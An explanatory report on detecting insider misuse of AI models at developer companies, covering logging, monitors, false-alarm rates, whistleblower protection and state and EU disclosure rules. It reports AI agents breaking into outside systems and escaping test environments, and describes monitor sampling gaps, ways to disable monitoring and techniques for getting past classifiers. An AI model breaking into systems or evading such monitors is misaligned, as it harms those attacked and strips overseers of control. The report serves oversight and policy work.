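When staff use a model, Fernhill's log records it, and they can't change or delete the entry. The log's three administrators have no access to the models. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. An administrator could rebuild the whole chain, so Fernhill sends the newest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour. A dishonest administrator could rewrite undetected only the entries made since the auditor last received a fingerprint. An alarm also sounds if a busy route suddenly stops producing entries.

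Anthropic's handling of customer data gives some guide to how long to keep logs of staff use. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, says that keeping no data for any customer would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. According to rud.is, the company is moving towards keeping 30 days of traffic on its most capable models because a cyberattack may consist of requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic caught several attacks that used stolen accounts or keys only by examining many requests together.

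Thirty days is too short a retention period for investigating insider misuse. Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months on its contractor platforms, and it could check what had happened only because it still had the transcripts. Fernhill keeps the text of a session for 18 months if any safeguard was off, and for 90 days otherwise. It keeps the other log fields, which reveal less, for two years. It pauses deletion for sessions under open investigation. Some evidence will still be deleted too early, but a permanent archive of dangerous answers and private work would attract attackers.

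### Blocking at once or reviewing later

A monitor can stop an action before it takes effect, or flag it for someone to examine afterwards. Anthropic uses both. In August 2026, it described a new classifier for its test environments. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For most other internal agents, Anthropic relies on monitors that read the records later.

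Blocking can prevent harm, but the monitor has to decide quickly, based only on what has happened so far. A later review can cover a month of sessions, use a slower and more capable model, and include a conversation with the project's manager, but it can't recover model weights that have already been stolen.

A false alarm also does more harm when it leads to an investigation than when it only blocks a session. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1,000 staff sessions a year at Fernhill, which has 300 employees. If the monitor blocks those sessions, the average employee is interrupted about three times a year and can ask a colleague to lift the block. If every flag leads to an investigation, Fernhill will wrongly suspect the average employee just as often, and few people would put up with that.

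Another drawback of blocking is that it shows insiders where the limit is, so they can reword a refused request until it passes. A silent alert doesn't let them know that the request was flagged. Blocking is also no use in sessions under an exemption, where the company has agreed to allow answers that are normally prohibited.

Fernhill blocks actions that are hard to reverse and that honest staff seldom need, such as copying weights or deleting logs. It also blocks prohibited requests from anyone without an exemption, and reviews everything else within a day. A reviewer also examines blocked attempts, since the person may try another route.

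### Why most alerts are false

Suppose staff and their agents run 1 million sessions a year, 10 of which involve misuse. A monitor that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent sessions would produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real. At 20 minutes each, they would take one reviewer about eight weeks of full-time work. The greater danger is that a reviewer who sees about 111 false alerts for every real one will close the real one without reading it properly. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on training environments, and the company has been tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

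If a share *m* of sessions involve misuse, and the monitor flags a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is *mc* / (*mc* + (1 − *m*)*f*). When misuse is this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add one true alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones.

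A company can also narrow what it monitors. Suppose 20,000 of the million sessions use an exemption or a model with reduced safeguards, and 8 of the 10 cases are among them.

| What the monitor covers | Misuse caught, out of 10 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Only the 20,000 sessions with reduced safeguards | 7.2 | 20 | 26% |
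| Those 20,000 as before, and the rest at a stricter setting | 8.2 | 30 | 22% |

In the last row, the monitor flags an ordinary session only when the evidence is strong. It catches half of the misuse in ordinary sessions and wrongly flags 1 session in 100,000. Overall, the company catches nearly as much misuse as when it watched everyone closely, with 3% of the false alerts.

This improvement depends on misuse being concentrated among people with special access, which seems likely, but nobody has measured it at an AI company. If misuse were spread evenly, the 20,000 sessions would contain 0.2 cases a year. Monitoring only those sessions would miss almost all misuse, and 0.9% of alerts would still be real.

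False alarms may also be more common in these sessions, because an evaluator testing for help with toxins asks the same questions as a poisoner. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of these sessions instead of 0.1%, it would produce 400 false alerts, and fewer than 2% of all alerts would be real. Fernhill's monitor therefore compares each session with the purpose on the exemption record, so it flags Adler for asking about malware but not for asking about toxins.

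A second check on the flagged sessions also helps. If it keeps 90% of the 9 true alerts and 5% of the 1,000 false ones, reviewers get about 58 alerts, of which 8 are true. But the two checks will probably make some of the same mistakes, since both read the same transcripts.

### What developers monitor

Anthropic has published the most detail. According to rud.is, its August 2026 Risk Report gave these rates for two automated monitors that read internal traffic after the fact:

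| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent tools | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other requests that involve tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

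Another automated stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers who specialise in AI control, the study of how to keep a possibly untrustworthy model from doing harm. The system therefore seems designed mainly to catch misbehaving models. It could also catch an employee who gives an agent a harmful task, but a monitor that checks only the output may miss what the employee asked for.

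An employee who types prohibited questions into an ordinary chat would probably fall into the last row. If the monitor picks requests at random, it has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰) of reading at least one of 100 such questions. The chance would be 18% at the 0.2% rate, and 94% for ten consequential actions by a coding agent. Even if the monitor reads a prohibited request, it might miss the violation.

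Anthropic also acknowledges that the monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it, though it described those ways only in the unredacted report. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misaligned models all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, since it learned of three break-ins during its own evaluations only after events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. Anthropic extended its monitoring at the end of August, so current coverage is probably better than the table suggests.

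The company's published goal is much broader. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of 19 October 2026, aims for an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027, in which the company has the central logs promised in its safety policy and searches them for concerning behaviour by both people and AI systems. The company wants to prevent theft and sabotage, and to make sure that nobody has tampered with training. It warns that its goals may change. More complete records would close the sampling gaps, but would also give the monitors many more innocent sessions to flag.

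OpenAI has told the Future of Life Institute that an AI monitor reads the full record of its internal coding agents' work. This is OpenAI's closest known equivalent to monitoring staff use, but the company did not say how many alerts the monitor raises or whether it covers staff who use a model without an agent. Google DeepMind left the institute's 2025 questions on internal deployment blank. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares both companies' published safety policies with those of ten other developers. The policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Such a policy can omit how the company would detect an employee misusing a model that falls below the thresholds.

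### How one insider case came to light

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account of the case. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden the device in toilet paper about two days earlier. Camera footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, on several dates near the room, which he was not authorised to enter. Prosecutors allege that on 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, his ID and a similar device. Prosecutors also allege that he had earlier used a productivity tool to ask repeatedly about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

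The authorities arrested Alfozan on 9 October and charged him with one count of intercepting private conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), and he faces up to five years in prison if convicted. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and OpenAI has said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

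On 24 November a judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the defence argued prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete.

According to prosecutors, the case began when staff noticed a device that should not have been there, and the records became useful afterwards. Many of the saboteurs in the CERT study were discovered in the same way. A monitor could have flagged the questions about meeting rooms, but employees ask such questions all the time, so nearly all the alerts would have been false. After the device was found, investigators knew which room and days to check, and the same questions became possible evidence. Logs can therefore be worth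 keeping even when no monitor could have identified the important entries at the time.

The case provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would catch someone who misused a deployment permission, because prosecutors don't accuse Alfozan of altering a model. An insider who raises a classifier's threshold leaves no physical evidence like the device behind a television in this case.

### Following up an alert

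At Fernhill, a reviewer first sees an alert with a number in place of the employee's name. Suppose an alert shows 40 requests for malware, made at 2 a.m. under an exemption for toxins. The reviewer can't explain the mismatch, so she saves the records and suspends the exemption, but the employee keeps their job and other access.

A second person, from the legal team, then agrees to reveal the name, Ruth Adler. The log shows that the requests came from an agent Adler had started the previous afternoon to run her toxin tests. The agent had opened the wrong folder and worked through a colleague's malware questions. Adler confirms this the next morning, and Fernhill restores her exemption and limits the agent to one folder.

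If the reviewer had gone to Adler's manager immediately, Adler might have spent the day under suspicion of writing malware. Even with a well-targeted monitor, about three in four alerts are false, so Fernhill investigates only the session until it has ruled out ordinary explanations.

### The risk to staff who raise concerns

An employee preparing to report a safety problem may look much like an insider preparing to steal. Both may collect internal documents, work odd hours, contact outsiders and complain about management. CERT's warning signs include conflict with colleagues, which anyone who keeps objecting to a launch is likely to have. Monitoring could therefore flag critics by mistake more often than other staff, even if nobody intends it. Managers with access to the logs could also misuse them, for example to find out who asked a chatbot about whistleblower law.

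A monitoring programme that frightens staff can make the company less secure. In nearly a third of the sabotage cases that CERT studied, someone else knew something about the insider's plans. Colleagues who distrust the investigators may not report what they know. For example, an engineer who finds a filter switched off may say nothing.

These worries are not a good reason to keep no logs, because logs can also clear people. Adler's log showed that she had not sent the requests, and without it Fernhill would have had only her word. The difficulty is that the company controls both the evidence and the investigation.

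OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows how hard such a dispute can be to settle. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

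The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

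Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. To assess these accounts, outsiders would need to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, none of which the public statements include.

The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company, and to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models. But agents often work under employees' accounts, so a company that reads everything its agents do will also read much of what its staff do. It needs rules on how it may use that information.

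### Protecting staff from misuse of the logs

Fernhill uses three protections: independent investigators, protected reporting and limits on the use of logs.

An outside investigator takes over if the employee has raised a safety concern in the past year, or if the alleged breach involves talking to an evaluator or a regulator. The board's independent directors choose the investigator, who has access to the logs. The employee sees the allegation and the relevant records, and can respond before anyone decides whether to dismiss them. In the Alfozan case, the judge said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should.

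An insider who expects to be caught could abuse this protection by filing a safety complaint first. Fernhill can therefore still suspend a dangerous permission immediately, whoever holds it, but can't dismiss the person until the investigator reports. An investigator paid by the company may want to be hired again, so Fernhill's directors appoint a different firm each time.

Fernhill runs a channel for protected reporting outside its monitored systems, and reports go to an independent director and an outside lawyer. It also gives staff a written list of the evaluators and regulators they may speak to, what they may share without asking, and who can clear the rest within two days. Such a list would at least give people an agreed rule to start from in a dispute like the one over Korbak's contact with METR. Some places, including California, legally protect certain reports by AI developers' staff,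 and a company's list can't take those rights away.

Fernhill's staff may search the logs only to enforce the usage policy, protect the company's systems or investigate a recorded incident. They may not use the logs to judge performance or to identify who used the reporting channel. Each search by name needs a case number and two people's agreement, and is recorded in a separate log that the independent directors can read.

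The directors also check whether investigators search critics' records more often than their colleagues'. Suppose 12 of Fernhill's 300 employees raised safety concerns last year, and investigators searched 20 employees' records by name. If raising concerns were unrelated to being searched, about one of the 20 would be a critic, and the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 2,000. Even then, the reason could be innocent, since people who work with the most dangerous models may have both more concerns and more alerts. The directors would have to read those critics' cases to find out.

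## Showing outsiders that the controls work

The directors of Fernhill, the invented company from the earlier examples, can read its logs and question its investigators. Customers and regulators usually have only the company's own account of its controls. California, New York and the European Union have written rules that require large AI developers to disclose some of this information, but companies still decide much of what the controls must achieve.

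### Describing a practice and meeting a standard

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties" and how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models.

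The law sets no minimum for either. A company could comply by accurately describing weak protection. It must then do what it described, because breaking its own framework can cost it up to $1 million per violation. A precise promise is therefore riskier than a vague one. If a company promises that two people approve every change to the weights, a single exception breaks the promise, whereas a promise of "appropriate access controls" is very hard to break.

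The framework also covers only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An employee who uses an unfiltered model to write scam emails breaks the usage policy, but the framework probably doesn't have to address that.

New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), follow California's law closely but are stricter in places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and file a statement with the state every two years. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each, and a state office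 can add reporting rules.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closer to setting a standard. Signing is optional, since developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and then put specific protections in place. Appendix 4.4 lists four against insider threats:

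- background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably obtain that access
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- isolation of models, so that they cannot copy themselves out
- checks of training data for signs of tampering.

A signatory to the code may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. Nearby appendices call for a register of every device that stores unreleased weights and for a check of who may access them at least every six months. None of these measures mentions prompts, configuration flags or classifier thresholds. The code comes closest in its testing rules, which require companies to consider whether anyone has deactivated a safeguard. It also defines insider threats as hostile acts and accidental leaks of a model, so a well-meant prompt edit would not count.

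The deadlines differ more than the duties do:

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from internal use | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | No separate summary; an updated report at least every six months on the most capable models on the market, with exceptions |
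| Serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In both states, unauthorised access to weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not otherwise have to report an employee who copied a model's weights and sold them. The EU code would require a report of the theft within five days. Anthropic probably would not have had to report to either state that its contractors worked without biology filters for eleven months, because it found no clear misuse.

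### Two staff changes under these rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes three gaps in these rules. It is unclear when the rules cover a model used only inside a company. Companies assess their models at set points, but internal models can change every day. Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist or what staff do with them.

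The first billing model made by Omar Reyes, a Fernhill researcher, shows how the gaps work in practice. It refused 84% of requests for help with fraud, compared with 97% for its parent. Suppose that he had shared it with 100 colleagues without waiting for the tests, and that Fernhill was large enough for the laws to apply. (With 300 employees, it might well not be.)

Reyes's model would count as a frontier model if its parent did, because the California and New York laws count the computing power from the original training run. But both laws define deployment as giving a model to a third party, so sharing Reyes's model with 100 colleagues would require no public report. Fernhill's framework has to cover the review of safeguards before staff use a model "extensively", but neither law defines that word. Kwon and Casper note that it could mean how long staff use a model, how much they use it,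 or how far they rely on its answers.

If Fernhill then sold the model to customers, it would have to publish a report only if the model was new or "substantially modified". Fernhill defines that term in its own framework, and might reasonably decide that 8,000 support conversations change little. Nobody outside the company would then know about the fraud result.

The EU code treats a fine-tuned model as a version of its parent. Fernhill would have to update its report if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the change had materially undermined its case for the model's safety. If it deliberately changed a model already on the market, it would have to finish updating the report before customers got the new version. But Fernhill would again judge whether a change was material. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and fine-tunes daily throughout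 February. By March it may be a very different model, although no single day's change was large enough to report. Fernhill avoids this problem by comparing each model with its last fully tested ancestor, and a regulator could require the same.

Suppose an engineer adds a line to the live system prompt that tells the chatbot to ignore any source critical of Fernhill's owner. The edit doesn't change the weights or create a new model, and it puts nobody in physical danger. California and New York would require nothing, unless Fernhill had promised in its framework to review prompts. In the EU, the prompt is part of the report on the model, so the regulator's copy would be out of date. Fernhill would have to correct that copy promptly only if it considered the change material to the model's risks. A customer who wants protection against edits like this will probably have to write it into a contract.

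Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without choosing among them. Duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether it runs with reduced safeguards. That would cover Reyes's model, but regulators would still rely on the company to tell them about it. A limit on the total computing power that staff use to run a model would be easier to verify, but it could miss a dangerous model that one person uses lightly. Regulators could also require an auditable record of every modification, or inspect companies regularly, as American nuclear regulators do with inspectors based at each plant. Of these, the record would probably address staff changes best, since it would include changes that a company considered too small to report.

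### What to report, and to whom

California asks for a summary of internal risk but says little about what it should contain. To fill that gap, Delaney and colleagues wrote a template designed to work under all three sets of rules. Its section on insiders follows their division into means, motive and opportunity.

For means, the company reports how much its internal models would help an insider. For motive, it summarises its vetting, every known breach of security rules, and how many people it flagged as a concern. The longest part, on opportunity, covers who has access, whether the company logs all use and looks for unusual patterns, which operations need several people's approval, and what happened when testers posed as insiders backed by a foreign intelligence service.

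The access counts are the easiest part to check. Fernhill's might look like this:

| What a person can do | Before the new controls | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Use an unreleased model | 300 | 120 |
| Fine-tune a model | 25 | 25 |
| Use a helpful-only model | 12 | 12 |
| Copy weights off the servers alone | 14 | 0 |
| Rewrite the live prompt alone | 46 | 0 |
| Turn off a safeguard by changing a flag alone | 65 | 0 |

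If a company reported only the counts that Delaney and colleagues ask for, it would leave out the last two rows, where Fernhill's largest problem used to be. Some people appear in several rows, so the company should also report the number of different people.

If a change undermines the company's safety argument, Delaney and colleagues want a new report within 14 days. They also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its conclusion and the reasons for any omissions. Giving those reasons would help with a problem in the Future of Life Institute's survey, where a blank answer could mean either caution or a missing safeguard.

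They would send the section on insiders only to regulators because it could help an attacker, as the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) could. California's legislators made a similar choice about internal risk in general. According to a legislative analysis of the bill, an amendment removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules, so only state officials receive the summaries.

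Charnock and colleagues argue that companies should tell the public more. Outsiders can then check a company's later conduct against its published claims. Companies may also copy a competitor that is visibly more careful, and people tend to do better work when they expect an audit. Charnock and colleagues would publish rough access counts, for example, but share sensitive details only with regulators and trusted third parties.

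The two proposals therefore disagree less than they seem to, and mainly about items such as the access counts. Publishing a rounded total is probably worthwhile. Knowing that about 40 people can use or make a helpful-only model would give an insider little help, but it would let a customer ask for an explanation if the number later doubled. Deciding whether to publish details of monitoring is harder. When Anthropic published the share of internal traffic that its monitors read, outsiders could see how low the coverage was in places, but so could any employee who wanted to avoid it. Anthropic described the ways to disable the monitoring only in its unredacted report, which seems a sensible limit on what to publish.

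Confidential reporting also depends on a regulator that can judge what it receives. Kwon and Casper point out that both state laws ask for summaries rather than the underlying test data, and provide no independent way to verify them. False statements are illegal in both states, but an official who has only a summary may never discover one.

### A test plan for an assessor

An assessor can get better evidence by testing the controls directly. Fernhill's independent directors hire an outside assessor each year and agree in advance what will count as failure. If Fernhill can't produce the records for a test, it fails that test.

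The assessor traces recent changes to their approvals, starting with the versions that the live servers ran, because a list of approvals would leave out any change that nobody approved. Fernhill makes about 650 high-risk changes in six months, and software can match all of them to signed approvals. The assessor then reads 60 at random to see whether the reviewers did their job. If 5% of the approvals were careless, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% were, the chance would be about 45%, so a clean sample doesn't show that every review was sound.

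The assessor lists every staff and contractor session from the past 30 days in which a safeguard was off, and checks that each one had an exemption covering the person, model, safeguard and date. Suppose 1,631 of 1,640 sessions match. The other nine belong to a researcher whose exemption had run out a week earlier, which means the filter didn't come back on when the exemption ended. The assessor also repeats Fernhill's weekly test messages to check that the log correctly shows which safeguards are running.

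An assessor can test the controls by submitting a harmless change that the system should refuse. Two directors authorise the test in writing and tell the head of security, but not the reviewers. The assessor works on a test account that no customer uses, but whose changes go through the same release system as the live product. Using an ordinary engineer's login, the assessor tries to add a meaningless word to the prompt, first by approving the change alone and then by altering it after others have approved it. In further attempts, the assessor uses the emergency route, has an AI agent act as the second approver, and submits an unsigned fine-tuned model.

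The EU code calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check defences against insiders but does not define the term. Such testing could include attempts like these, and a company could also test whether a reviewer gives in when a senior colleague asks for a favour.

One test measures how long staff take to notice and reverse a change. The directors have the release system let one harmless fault through to the test account, where software simulates customers. The fault makes the chatbot end every answer with the name of a fruit. The assessor schedules the test for 3 a.m. on a Sunday and doesn't warn the on-call engineers.

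The company should base the time limit on how much harm it is willing to accept. If Fernhill's first release stage carries 4,000 conversations an hour, and the directors will accept at most 5,000 faulty ones, staff have 75 minutes. The directors allow 60 minutes for detection and 15 for reversal. Suppose an alert sounds after 35 minutes, and ten minutes later every server but one has the old prompt back. The last server keeps a saved copy of the faulty prompt for three more hours. Fernhill misses the limit, because the reversal isn't complete until every server is correct.

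| Test | What counts as failure | What needs fixing but isn't a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trace changes | Any live version that the required people had not approved beforehand in exactly that form | An approval from someone who never opened the test results |
| Compare exemptions | Any session with a safeguard off and no current exemption to cover it | An exemption that nobody has used for 30 days |
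| Refused change | Any attempt that reaches a server | A refusal that raises no alert, since an insider could keep trying |
| Detection and reversal | More than 60 minutes to notice, or more than 15 to restore every server | A reversal that only one engineer knew how to carry out |

One exception is enough to fail the first three tests. Fernhill built its release system to make such exceptions impossible, so any exception reveals a way round it that other people could use. The assessor should try the same route again after the repair.

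A company may pass the tests and still have a route that nobody listed, so the assessor picks some routes from the computing bill as well as the inventory. The tests also wouldn't reveal two colluding reviewers or a skilled insider who can forge the records.

### How much outsiders check now

No outside reviewer appears to have published results like these for an AI developer. The closest work deals with neighbouring questions.

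METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, on the risk that Anthropic's models could automate research and development, and had access to some non-public material. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR found the report's evidence for this inadequate, and agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

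METR was willing to say publicly that Anthropic hadn't proved its point, which is a good sign for outside review. But METR's review of that section did not cover the missing filters on the contractor platforms, which later led Anthropic to raise its risk rating. A customer who read that METR had reviewed the report might easily have assumed that METR had checked more than it did.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered questions in writing and in conversation. Such a review can find weak arguments but may miss a way around the controls that the documents don't mention. METR's David Rein came much closer to a real test by attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

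Government testers in Britain and the United States have had access to unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. They found ways past them, including coded messages and prompts that defeated the safeguards generally, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Because these tests only cover getting past a filter that is running, they don't show whether an employee can turn it off.

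Reviewers can examine only what a company lets them see. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked for the logs. In a letter of 2 September 2026, he complained that Anthropic had withheld them and had not fully answered most of his questions (Casar, 2026). Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour, and Casar replied that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. Anthropic had good reason not to publish raw records of cyberattacks, but it could show them to an independent reviewer. It had already agreed to work with METR on a review of the incidents, but the review was still to come when Casar wrote.

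The law is unlikely to fill the gap soon. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers follow their own safety rules. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties. The EU code calls for outside security reviews when a company's internal expertise is inadequate, but it leaves the company to judge its own expertise. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin only in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

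For now, a business customer can ask a supplier when someone outside the company last tried to make an unapproved change, which routes they tried, and whether any attempt worked. A supplier can answer all three without revealing how its controls work.
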